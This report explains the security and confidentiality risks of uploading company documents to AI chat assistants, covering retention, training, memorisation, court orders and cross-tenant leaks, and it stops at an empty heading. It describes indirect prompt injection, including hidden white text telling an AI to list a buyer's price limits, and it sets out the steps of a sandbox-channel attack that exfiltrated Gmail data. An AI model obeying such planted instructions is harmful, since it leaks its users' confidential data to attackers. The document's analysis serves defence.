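# Security and confidentiality risks of uploading company documents to AI chat assistants

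## What happens to a document after it is uploaded

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each uses a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. Companies upload files to these assistants to summarise contracts, check spreadsheets and find information in old reports. An uploaded document passes through the systems of the provider, the company that runs the assistant and holds the uploaded files. Providers serve many customer organisations, called tenants, on shared machines and software.

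In the second quarter of 2026, 52% of US workers told Gallup that they used AI in their jobs, and 15% used it daily, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 38% of employed US adults use chatbots for tasks at work. Neither figure is specifically about files. The closest data on files are from October 2024, when Pew Research Center (2025) asked workers who had used a chatbot on the job what they had done with it. About half had edited or drafted text, and about four in ten had summarised documents or meetings.

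A buyer in a purchasing department might upload a supplier's quotation to a chat assistant, along with a secret spreadsheet listing the most the company will pay for each part. The buyer then asks which lines of the quotation are too expensive. This routine request gives the assistant both a document the supplier wrote and one the supplier would like to see, because a supplier who knew the company's limits could price every part just below them.

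### From the file to the model

The browser sends both files over an encrypted connection, and the provider stores a copy. ChatGPT accepts documents of up to 512 MB and two million tokens (the word fragments used to measure text length), according to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, and can save them in a library separate from the conversation. Copilot Chat, the version of Microsoft's assistant that cannot search a company's files by itself, saves uploads to the user's OneDrive, the cloud storage included with the company's Microsoft account. Providers encrypt stored files, which helps protect the contents if someone steals a disk. The provider's own software can still read the files because it has to decrypt them to process the text.

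A program called an extractor then turns the PDF or Office file into plain text, because the model takes in text and, in most products, images. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes how processing varies by file type. ChatGPT Enterprise extracts the text from Word and PowerPoint files but leaves out any pictures. It processes spreadsheets with a Python program. It reads both text and images in a PDF attached to a message, but only the text if the same PDF is saved as a project file. For Claude, the system turns every PDF page into an image and supplies the extracted text alongside it, typically 1,500 to 3,000 tokens of text per page, according to Anthropic's *PDF support*.

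Page images show the model something closer to what a person sees, but they are expensive. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, puts the cost of extracting text from Office files at roughly a hundredth of that, and gives this as a reason why text extraction dominates in practice. Whoever builds an extractor has to choose which parts of the file it reads, whether it applies display rules such as number formats, and in what order it writes out text that the page arranges in two dimensions. Any of these choices can make the model's input differ from what a person sees on the screen.

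The model's context is all the text it receives for one answer: the provider's system instructions, the buyer's request, the file text and the results of any tools the assistant has used. The context has a maximum length. Short documents go in whole, but for long ones the assistant uses retrieval, which means it searches a store of documents and places the best-matching passages in the context. Software first cuts the text into passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers representing the passage's meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a search for "penalty for late delivery" can find a clause about liquidated damages that a keyword search would miss.

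According to OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise inserts up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text into the model's context, which holds 128,000 tokens (about 200 pages), and also puts all of the text into a private search index. When several documents together exceed the limit, ChatGPT divides 55,000 tokens evenly among them and then another 55,000 in proportion to what is left of each. If the buyer attaches a 30,000-token quotation and a 150,000-token framework contract, each gets 27,500 tokens in the first round. That leaves 2,500 tokens of the quotation and 122,500 of the contract, so the second round adds about 1,100 and 53,900 respectively. The model then has 95% of the quotation and 54% of the contract, and it receives the rest only if a search retrieves it.

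OpenAI reserves the right to change these numbers without notice, and other products have different limits. Anthropic, for example, accepts up to 600 PDF pages per request from software developers if the model's context is large enough. The general arrangement is more stable. As a side effect, the assistant can keep using passages from a file left in a project to answer later questions, long after the person who uploaded it has forgotten about it.

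### Code, searches and leftover copies

The price limits are in a spreadsheet, so the assistant processes them with Python. The model writes a short program, and the provider runs it in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment for running code on uploaded files. The program might open the spreadsheet, match its part numbers to the lines of the quotation and print the differences. Whatever it prints goes back into the context. The other rows stay only in the sandbox unless the model writes another program to print them.

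Claude users never share a sandbox, according to Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*. Internet access varies by product and plan. The environment that ChatGPT uses for data analysis cannot make external web requests, according to OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*. On Claude's individual plans, network access is on by default so that the assistant can install software packages from approved sources. It is off by default for new Enterprise customers, but their administrators can allow access to chosen domains or to nearly the whole internet. Anthropic calls the second option the riskiest.

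If web search is on, Copilot Chat may also build a query from terms in an uploaded document and send it to Bing, which operates outside the boundary that protects Microsoft 365 data. In an example from Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, a user uploads an internal paper on clean energy and asks whether a company called Fabrikam has announced a similar approach. Bing receives the query "Fabrikam clean energy policy announcements". Copilot Chat does not send the whole document or the identity of the user or tenant. But a query that joined a supplier's name to the part number of an unreleased product would still reveal confidential information.

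The assistant might reply to the buyer that eleven lines are too expensive and show the limit beside each. That answer is a new confidential document, and deleting the spreadsheet does not delete it. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* describes deleting a chat and deleting a saved file as separate steps, and Microsoft lists several places where Copilot data remains.

| What remains | Where | What removes it |
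|---|---|---|
| Conversation, including text quoted from files | ChatGPT account | The user or a workspace policy deletes it; OpenAI then schedules permanent deletion within 30 days |
| Saved file | ChatGPT library | A separate deletion; backups may keep the file for up to 30 more days |
| Unsaved file | ChatGPT Enterprise | Some expire after 48 hours |
| Uploaded file | A Copilot folder in the user's OneDrive | The user or the company's retention policy |
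| Prompts and answers | Exchange, the company's mail system | The company's retention policy |

OpenAI makes exceptions to its deletion periods for security and legal obligations. Microsoft says Copilot Chat no longer retains an uploaded document once the session ends, but the file can remain in OneDrive for years, where investigators at the company that uploaded it can search it. Servers also keep working copies that users don't see, including prefix caches, which store intermediate results so that a server can skip recomputing the opening text of a request if it has already processed that text.

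### Files reached through a connector

The buyer could leave the price limits where they are stored and let the assistant fetch them through a connector, which is a link that lets the assistant read or act in another service, such as mail or cloud storage. OpenAI now calls its connectors "apps". A person chooses each file to upload, whereas an assistant using a connector searches everything the link can reach and picks the files itself.

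That reach is usually wide. OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* lists permissions that include reading every file the signed-in user can access and, if the company has turned on write actions, changing those files. (SharePoint is Microsoft's system for shared company files.) Claude also inherits each person's permissions from the connected service. Anthropic says custom connectors that run on a shared credential are an exception, because they can reach whatever the credential can open, no matter who is asking.

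Whether a connector creates a second copy of the files depends on its type, so a company that wants to know where its price limits are stored has to check which type it has switched on. OpenAI's ordinary apps fetch passages when a user asks a question and build no lasting index, though the passages count as part of the conversation. Its "sync" apps copy content in advance. They split it into passages, compute embeddings, store both and check the source for changes every hour, according to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026). Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365 works on demand for company accounts and does not cache file content.

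Connectors can also send, edit and share content. According to the June 2026 whitepaper, ChatGPT requires the user's confirmation before any external write action. OpenAI's help page *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes looser settings. By default, the assistant may take "low-risk" actions without asking, and for some apps a user can allow all actions, so supported ones may run without further confirmation. It would be unwise to count on a human check without looking at the settings. The help page also describes tasks that start automatically when a new Gmail message arrives, so a supplier's email can reach the model before anyone in purchasing has opened it.

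### Why the ability is dual-use

A chat assistant can read any text in a file and act on it with the user's access. This capability is dual-use, meaning it can serve legitimate or harmful ends, because both the user and whoever wrote the file can use it.

Suppose the quotation contains a note that the prices for items 4 to 9 include freight and that the customer should compare them on that basis. A good assistant takes the note into account. Now suppose the quotation also contains a request, in white type, for any AI system reading it to list the customer's internal price limits. Both enter the context by the same route, and both are requests about how to handle the document. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection, and it is "indirect" when it arrives in a file or other content rather than from the user. Providers cannot simply build assistants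 that ignore every instruction in a file, because users often want those instructions followed, for example to fill in a form as its notes require or to apply a manual's method to their data.

Anthropic warns that someone can plant instructions in a file or website that trick Claude into reading sensitive data from a connected source and sending it out through the sandbox. It also says Claude can leak only what it can reach in that conversation through the prompt, the project or active connections. This restriction gives the buyer only modest protection, because Claude needs the price limits for the task, and a mailbox connector left on from last week would also give it access to years of negotiations.

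### Who can cause harm

Some leaks are accidental. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, a government body, gives as its first example an employee who pastes a customer's emails into a chatbot for a summary without noticing the personal details in them. Beyond such accidents, four parties can do harm, and each has different access.

A supplier who sends a quotation, or anyone who alters it on its way to the buyer, controls only that file. Li assumes this kind of attacker, who can shape a document's content and structure but cannot influence the extractor, the system instructions, the model or the application. The supplier also cannot see the conversation, so it can gain only through the assistant, either from a comparison that wrongly favours its bid or from price limits sent somewhere it can read them. It can skew the comparison without injecting an instruction, by supplying a file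 whose extracted text differs from what the buyer sees.

Another tenant is a customer that has no part in the conversation but uses the same service, sharing its storage, search systems, sandboxes and caches. This customer can see the price limits only if the provider's separation between customers fails, because of a bug or an attack. A failure that lets one tenant read another's data is called cross-tenant leakage.

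Keeping a document inside the company's tenant does not protect it from colleagues who lack permission to read it, because they use the same tenant. Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a single index of the text files in the whole organisation's SharePoint, and Microsoft undertakes to show each person only passages from files they already have permission to open. An engineer without access to the purchasing department's spreadsheet should therefore learn nothing from it by asking Copilot what the company pays for bearings. This depends on the permission check working and on somebody having set the permissions properly. If the spreadsheet is on a site that all staff can open, Copilot can quote it to the engineer within the rules, even if the engineer didn't know the file existed.

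The last party is the provider itself, or someone with power over it, such as an intruder in its network or a court that can order it to hand over records. This party can reach more data than any other, because the provider's systems must at some point handle the stored files, the search index, the conversation and the logs in readable form. The provider also needs no trick to get the price limits. To keep them confidential, the purchasing department relies on the provider's promises and internal controls, which it can read about but mostly cannot inspect.

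## What the provider keeps, trains on and can be made to hand over

Whether a provider may train a model on the buyer's price limits depends mainly on the kind of account the buyer used. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise not to train on business customers' content without permission, and Microsoft says it does not train Copilot's models on Microsoft 365 Copilot conversations. Personal accounts have looser terms and are easy to confuse with business accounts. The Copilot app, for example, accepts both a personal email address and a work account, with different privacy terms for each.

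### Training and retention

OpenAI may train on the files, prompts and answers in a personal ChatGPT account unless the user opts out. Opting out covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic required existing consumer users to choose a training setting to keep using Claude after October 8, 2025. If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep the data for up to five years with identifying details removed, according to its *How long do you store my data?*.

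According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google may train on chats and uploaded files from personal Gemini accounts while a setting called Keep Activity is on. Even with the setting off, if a user sends feedback, such as a complaint that Gemini compared prices wrongly, Google collects the last 24 hours of the chat, including uploads, and may use them to improve its models.

Microsoft has published two incompatible accounts of how its consumer Copilot handles uploaded files. In September 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it deleted the files after 30 days and never trained on them, whatever the user's settings. In its support FAQ, Microsoft says it keeps files for up to 18 months and that whether it trains on them depends on the user's choice. A company should assume the less protective account is correct.

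| Account | Does the provider train on uploads? | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them |
| ChatGPT Business and Enterprise | Only if the company opts in | Until the user deletes them; Enterprise owners can set a limit of 90 days or more |
| Claude, personal | If the user allows it | Until the user deletes them; up to five years in training data |
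| Claude Team and Enterprise | Only with the company's permission | Until the user deletes them or the company's policy removes them |
| Gemini, personal | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | 18 months by default; 72 hours with Keep Activity off |
| Gemini app, Workspace account | Only with the company's permission | 18 months by default; administrators can choose 3 or 36, or turn history off |
| Copilot, personal | Microsoft's statements conflict | The user can delete them at any time |
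| Microsoft 365 Copilot | No | The company's policy decides |

Anthropic and OpenAI erase deleted chats within 30 days. But if Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage rules, the company may keep the text for two years and the safety scores for seven. This applies to business customers too, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Once human reviewers have read a consumer chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

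Files can also outlast the conversation. ChatGPT automatically saves eligible uploads to the user's library, and a file deleted from there can stay in a trash folder for up to 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT*. If an employee adds the price limits to a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up for a particular job, OpenAI keeps them until someone deletes that GPT. Google's research tool, Gemini Notebook, copies each file it takes from the company's Google Drive. Google warns that the company's sharing and storage-region settings do not apply to the copy.

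### Who at the provider may read the files

OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors open consumer content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, deal with legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It logs every access and advises people not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review.

Google disconnects some consumer chats from the user's account and sends them to reviewers, including contractors. Removing the account link does little to protect a confidential document, because a price list with the company's name at the top still identifies the company. Google promises Workspace customers no human review without permission. Companies can also encrypt files with keys that Google does not hold, so that no Google employee or system can read them, but then Gemini cannot read them either.

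Microsoft said in a 2024 version of its Copilot documentation that Microsoft 365 Copilot had opted out of the human review that the Azure OpenAI service used to detect abuse. Microsoft also said its automatic monitoring gave it no standing access to customer data.

### What "zero data retention" covers

Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's prompts or the model's answers after it has returned the answer. This mostly applies to the API, which software developers use to send requests to a model. Customers who use an ordinary chat window usually do not have this protection, even on an expensive plan. Anthropic, for example, excludes the chat interfaces of Claude Team and Claude Enterprise from its standard arrangement, according to *API and data retention*.

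OpenAI normally keeps API logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs, but this exclusion does not cover files stored through the API or the search indexes built from them, which remain until the customer deletes them.

Anthropic's zero-retention arrangement similarly covers a PDF sent inside a request, but not one first stored with Anthropic's file service. It also excludes running code on a file, and Anthropic may keep data for up to 30 days from the environment where the code runs. The buyer's spreadsheet comparison would therefore lose this protection when Claude runs Python. Anthropic generally does not block such requests, so a developer could lose the protection without noticing.

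In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos series. It argues in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some misuse, such as an attacker trying hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt, is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. Approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

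Many companies in regulated industries found this hard to accept. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's response, which is to let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage and have their own staff check the flags. Anthropic planned to phase this in from autumn 2026, and its *Covered Models* describes a temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers in the meantime. OpenAI previewed a comparable system in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

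Both companies make exceptions to zero retention. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic still applies its two-year rule to flagged chats. OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that the safety software flags.

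### How a model could repeat a document it was trained on

Storage and training expose a document in different ways. A stored file reaches another customer only if access controls fail, for instance because someone leaves the storage open to the internet. Training on the file changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and many customers share the same weights. Deleting the file afterwards does not reverse the change. Anthropic says that when a user opts out of training, their data remains in models it has already trained and in training runs under way.

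Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to make the correct next token of a passage more likely. For "the supplier shall deliver within thirty", the model can learn to predict "days" from thousands of other contracts. It can learn to predict the company's secret limit for one bearing only by memorising it, because nothing else in the data helps. One appearance usually changes the weights too little for the model to reproduce the number later, but each further appearance pushes them in the same direction.

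Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, devised a way to measure this. They inserted random strings into training data and then ranked every possible string of the same form by how likely the model found it. They defined a string's exposure as

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the inserted string).

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so its exposure is about 30 if the model ranks it first and about 1 if it ranks halfway down the list. An attacker needs far fewer guesses to find a number with high exposure.

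Later studies recovered real training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and checked 1,800 passages that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 were, including one person's contact details. Some of the memorised passages came from a single document, though that document often repeated them many times.

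Models are much more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in their training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. Knowing the surrounding text also helps an attacker. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues prompted a six-billion-parameter model with the text that preceded each test passage. It completed 33% of the passages correctly when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450. They deliberately included a lot of repeated text in the test set, so these rates don't apply to ordinary documents.

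Researchers have also extracted training data from commercial assistants. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted more than 10,000 distinct training passages from ChatGPT for about $200, using a prompt that made it abandon its usual conversational behaviour. They could confirm a passage only by finding it in a large collection of public web text, so their count would have missed any private uploads. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce almost all of the first Harry Potter novel after bypassing its safeguards, but got only about 4% of it from GPT-4.1. A famous novel has many copies and quotations online, so these results are weak evidence of whether a model would reproduce a single uploaded spreadsheet.

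For the buyer, a single upload to a personal account carries a small risk of this kind, though nobody has measured it for uploaded files. The risk grows if several colleagues upload nearly the same price list every week. A supplier would have an advantage over a random attacker because it already knows the part numbers listed next to the secret prices. OpenAI says it reduces the personal information in its training data, but a filter for personal information probably wouldn't remove prices. Companies that train a model on their own files create the same risk internally, because employees may be able to extract the contents of files they don't have permission to open.

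### When staff use the wrong account

In March 2023, Samsung allowed staff in its chip division to use ChatGPT. Within about three weeks, it had found three cases of employees entering confidential material, according to the magazine *Economist Korea*. Two had pasted in source code, and one had entered a meeting transcript to get minutes. In May, Bloomberg reported that Samsung had banned generative AI on company devices, partly because it could not easily retrieve or delete data on outside servers. Neither report showed that ChatGPT had repeated the confidential material to another user.

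In January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded contracting documents marked "For Official Use Only" to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The files were sensitive but not classified. The uploads set off automated security alerts and led the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, to assess the possible damage.

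Gottumukkala had obtained special permission to use ChatGPT, which the department blocked for most other employees. CISA described his use as short-term and limited. Politico did not learn what the assessment concluded and reported no evidence that anyone outside OpenAI had obtained the files. The security software detected the uploads but could not retrieve the files.

### What a court can demand

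A court order can override a provider's deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and its lawyers wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. Chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary therefore stayed on OpenAI's servers.

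OpenAI said the order covered personal accounts, API customers without zero retention, and even the business plan then called ChatGPT Team. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero retention. The duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep some of the data it had already saved.

The plaintiffs needed a separate order to get access to preserved chats. In November 2025 Wang told OpenAI to give them a sample of 20 million consumer conversations after removing identifying details, and in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision. He reasoned that users had given their chats to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose telephones the government taps. A protective order restricts who may see the sample. If an employee had pasted a contract into a personal account, the company would have had no say in whether the chat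 was in the sample, and its main protections would be the removal of identifying details and the limits on access.

Opponents in a lawsuit can also ask the company itself for its chats. Business subscriptions make these easier to find. For example, OpenAI says compliance administrators can export library files from ChatGPT Enterprise. A company that expects litigation may have to suspend its own deletion policy.

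A company can normally withhold some documents from an opponent in a lawsuit. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, but sharing them with an outsider usually ends the protection. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. This protection is harder to lose, because it generally ends only when the material is disclosed to an opponent or in a way that makes an opponent likely to obtain it.

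In February 2026 two federal courts reached different results on whether chatbot material was protected from disclosure. In *United States v. Heppner*, a defendant facing fraud charges had used a consumer version of Claude to prepare documents about his defence, and later gave them to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied. Claude was not a lawyer, the lawyers had not told Heppner to use it, and he could not expect confidentiality because Anthropic's consumer privacy policy allowed the company to train on chats and disclose them to authorities.

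In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti ruled that a woman representing herself did not have to hand over her work with ChatGPT. He treated the chatbot as a tool and found that using it had not disclosed her work product to an opponent. The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because Warner was preparing her own case, while Heppner had lawyers who had not directed his work. Neither ruling binds other courts, and neither dealt with a business account whose terms forbid training. Such terms should help a company argue that it kept a document confidential.

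Rakoff also said that Heppner would have given up the privilege in anything his lawyers told him if he entered it into Claude. On that reasoning, a buyer who uploads a lawyer's memo about the framework contract to a personal account could endanger the privilege in the memo itself. The company could reply that it holds the privilege and that the buyer had no authority to give it up.

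## How one customer's documents can reach another customer

A provider that never trains on a company's files can still show them to another customer by mistake. Giving every customer its own machines would be expensive, so uploaded files pass through connections, memory, sandboxes and disks that other customers also use. The provider's software has to keep track of whose data it is handling at each point. If it loses track, another customer may see the data by accident, and an attacker who knows about the fault can retrieve it deliberately.

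### A shared pool of connections

On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users saw titles from other people's chat histories, and OpenAI took the service offline. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the leak to ordinary server software rather than the language model.

ChatGPT's servers kept frequently used account information in Redis, a program that holds data in memory, so that they didn't have to query the main database for every request. They also kept a pool of open connections to Redis. To look something up, server code took a connection from the pool, sent its request, read the reply and returned the connection for reuse.

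Replies waited in a queue, and the code took the first one in line as the answer to its own request. That works as long as everyone who sends a request also collects the reply. A bug in redis-py, the open-source library that managed the connections, broke this rule. Suppose Anna and Ben are both using ChatGPT:

1. The server asks Redis for Anna's account details.
2. It cancels the request after sending it but before reading the reply, perhaps because Anna has closed the page.
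3. The library puts the connection back in the pool, with Anna's details still waiting in it.
4. The server borrows the same connection to look up Ben's details and reads the first reply in line, which is Anna's.

Usually the leftover reply was the wrong type of data, and Ben would have seen only an error. But if both requests were for the same type of data, Anna's details looked like a valid answer and the server showed them to Ben. The bug did little harm until 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, when OpenAI changed its servers, causing a spike in cancelled requests.

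Besides chat titles, the bug may have shown users the first message of someone else's new conversation if both were active at about the same time. It may also have exposed payment information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window, including names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believed other people had seen very few subscribers' data, because it appeared only in misdirected confirmation emails and on one account page. ChatGPT did not yet accept uploaded documents, but a chat title can itself be confidential if, for example, it names a supplier and a planned price cut.

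OpenAI sent the Redis maintainers a patch for the bug. It also added a check that data returned from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. The check is the broader protection because it should catch a misdirected reply whatever the cause.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, responded to the breach with an emergency ban on ChatGPT. After a long investigation, it announced a €15 million fine in December 2024. Most of the case concerned other matters. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, the Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed users. According to Gupta (2024), in *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*, the breach affected about 440 people in Italy, and OpenAI had not reported it to the authority.

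The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026 (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026). It held that Italy had no authority to judge OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Under EU rules a company can deal with a single lead regulator, and for OpenAI that had become Ireland's. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had protected its users' data adequately.

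### Answers sent to the wrong customer

A request to a model also passes through load balancers, which spread work over many machines, and through routers and queues that choose a machine and return its answer. An answer can go to the wrong customer if two requests get the same identifier or if a server reuses a connection it should have closed.

On June 5, 2026, software developers using the Claude API reported getting answers to questions they had not asked, according to cside's *AI API security* (2026). In at least one widely shared case, one person's task appeared in an unrelated user's answer. Several developers said they had checked their own software carefully before blaming Anthropic's.

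Anthropic's status page listed "elevated errors" on Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, but no data leak. Anthropic began investigating at about 15:19 UTC, had identified the problem by 15:43 and marked it resolved by 18:28. cside, which sells web-page monitoring software and has a commercial interest in such incidents, still called the leak an early interpretation and did not say how many people were affected. The user reports are plausible because OpenAI's 2023 bug produced the same symptom. They remain unconfirmed, and screenshots cannot settle the matter, because a language model can write an irrelevant answer without any routing error.

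A person using a chat window would probably notice an answer about somebody else's business, but automated software might not. If the buyer's company uses the API to summarise quotations and file the results, a swapped answer could put another company's information into the buyer's supplier records, and that other company might receive the buyer's summary. cside advises developers to check that each answer has the expected structure before using it, and to keep enough information about requests and answers to recognise a mismatch later. A structural check would miss a swap between two customers who had both asked for a summary of a quotation.

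### Telling a leak from an invented answer

Adam Uzonyi, an independent security researcher, was using ChatGPT for ordinary purposes when it gave him what looked like another person's medical information. He describes what happened next in *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (2026). He reported the answer to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that reward outsiders for reporting security flaws. A reviewer closed the report as "not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact. Bugcrowd's records show a follow-up report marked as a duplicate, then a third report headed "urgent".

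OpenAI and Bugcrowd later reopened the case. They said a broader internal review had confirmed the underlying technical issue, which "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed it, gave the report the top priority rating, P1, and paid Uzonyi $2,000.

OpenAI acknowledged that Uzonyi had seen unexpected output that appeared to contain sensitive information unrelated to his conversation. It did not confirm that the information was genuine or belonged to another user. Uzonyi claims in his paper's abstract that OpenAI did confirm this, but the chronology he reconstructed from Bugcrowd's records contradicts the abstract and is the better evidence. OpenAI has not published the cause or said whether anyone else was affected.

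Uzonyi offers two possible explanations. A fault in a cache could have attached stored results from one user's request to another's, or a search of uploaded files could have run without filtering by owner. He thinks the second would fit an answer that seemed to come from a structured file. He did not run controlled tests of either and had no access to OpenAI's logs.

A leaked document and an invented one can look the same to the user. A language model continues the text in its context plausibly, so if a user asks for a summary of a medical report that failed to load, the model may summarise a report that does not exist, with a name, a date of birth and a diagnosis that fits the symptoms. If a fault puts a stranger's real report into the context, the model will summarise that one just as fluently. The model could also be repeating a real record that it memorised in training, which would be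 a different privacy failure.

Running the prompt again does little to distinguish these possibilities. An invented patient will probably have a different name the second time, because the model chooses its words partly at random. A leak that depends on two requests colliding usually won't recur either. Failure to reproduce the output was therefore a poor reason to close the report. Asking the model where the information came from is no better, since it can invent that answer too.

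Uzonyi argues that detailed and consistent personal data should count as a sign of a real leak. This is weak evidence, because models are good at inventing consistent details. His main proposal, which doesn't depend on this argument, is that a reviewer with access to internal records should check whether the data is authentic before anyone closes a report of a suspected leak.

The provider can check a suspicious answer most directly by looking at the context the model received for it. If the patient's name is there and the user did not supply it, another part of the system must have supplied it, and the labels on the retrieved passages or cached data may show which account they came from. The provider can also search other users' files and conversations for distinctive details from the answer.

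A match would be unlikely to happen by chance. Suppose the answer contains a nine-digit patient number, and the provider stores a million records with such numbers. A random number would match one of them about once in a thousand tries (10⁶ ÷ 10⁹). If the date of birth in the answer also agrees with that record, the chance of both matching falls to about one in 30 million, because there are about 30,000 possible dates in 80 years. The match would show that the record is real, but the provider would still need the logged context to find out whether the model had received the record by mistake or memorised it.

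Finding no match is weaker evidence, because the owner may have deleted the file. Zero data retention makes the check harder, because it removes the copies an investigator would need. A provider could ease this problem by logging which account supplied each passage in the context, without storing the text. An investigator could then use the log to detect a mix-up.

The owner of a document can often recognise it at once. If ChatGPT showed a supplier a list of a buyer's price limits, the buyer could confirm in a minute that the numbers were real. The supplier would have no such quick way to check them, and would have an obvious reason not to ask the buyer.

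### Services that sandboxes share

ChatGPT's sandboxes had no direct internet access, so they fetched extra software packages from an internal repository. Sandboxes from different accounts could all reach this repository, although they could not connect to one another.

Check Point Research, part of a security company, reported on September 8, 2026, in *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* that sandboxes could also leave messages in the repository. A sandbox could attach notes, called properties, to the items stored there, and any other sandbox could read them. The researchers wrote a property from one account and read it from another moments later, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. They split data too large for one property into pieces and reassembled it on the receiving side.

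To steal anything, an attacker also had to make the victim's assistant use this channel. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) explains how the attack worked:

1. The attacker gets an instruction into the victim's conversation. The victim might paste in a prompt from the attacker, open a conversation the attacker has shared, or use a custom GPT with the instruction hidden in its settings.
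2. The attacker leaves a command in the repository.
3. The victim sends an ordinary message. ChatGPT answers it, but the planted instruction also makes it fetch the command from the repository.
4. ChatGPT carries out the command with the victim's permissions and writes the result to the repository.
5. The attacker's own ChatGPT session reads the result.

In the demonstration, the attacker obtained email data from the victim's connected Gmail account, and needed neither the victim's password nor a server to receive the data. Cutting the sandbox off from the internet would not have prevented this, because the data travelled between two accounts inside OpenAI's own systems. The researchers had already described a separate route from the sandbox to the public internet in Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026).

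As with other injected instructions, the attacker could take only what the victim's session could reach. OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the repository, and the channel no longer worked by the time Check Point finished its report. The evidence comes from Check Point's tests on accounts, and no victims have been reported. Check Point warned that other assistants might have the same weakness.

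Giving each user a separate sandbox may not be enough either. Until May 2024, ChatGPT ran all of a user's custom GPTs in one sandbox, according to Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*. A GPT published by a stranger could therefore read or overwrite files the user had given to a private GPT. Files didn't pass directly from one user to another, but the user had no reason to expect this sharing between GPTs.

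### Mistakes in application logic

A connected service can send an assistant the wrong company's data even when the assistant works correctly. In May 2025, Asana, which makes project management software, launched a server that let AI assistants read and change information in its customers' accounts. The server used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for building connectors. In June, Asana discovered that a flaw in the server's logic could expose one organisation's data to the server's users at other organisations.

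Asana took the server offline, fixed the flaw and restored the service later that month. It said about 1,000 customers were affected and attributed the exposure to a bug, not a break-in. That number includes every customer whose data the flaw could have exposed, and outsiders may have read data from far fewer.

A security review of ChatGPT or Claude doesn't cover the services that a company links to it through connectors. The company also has to trust whoever runs those services, and any new software they have built to make their data available to assistants.

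### Open file storage

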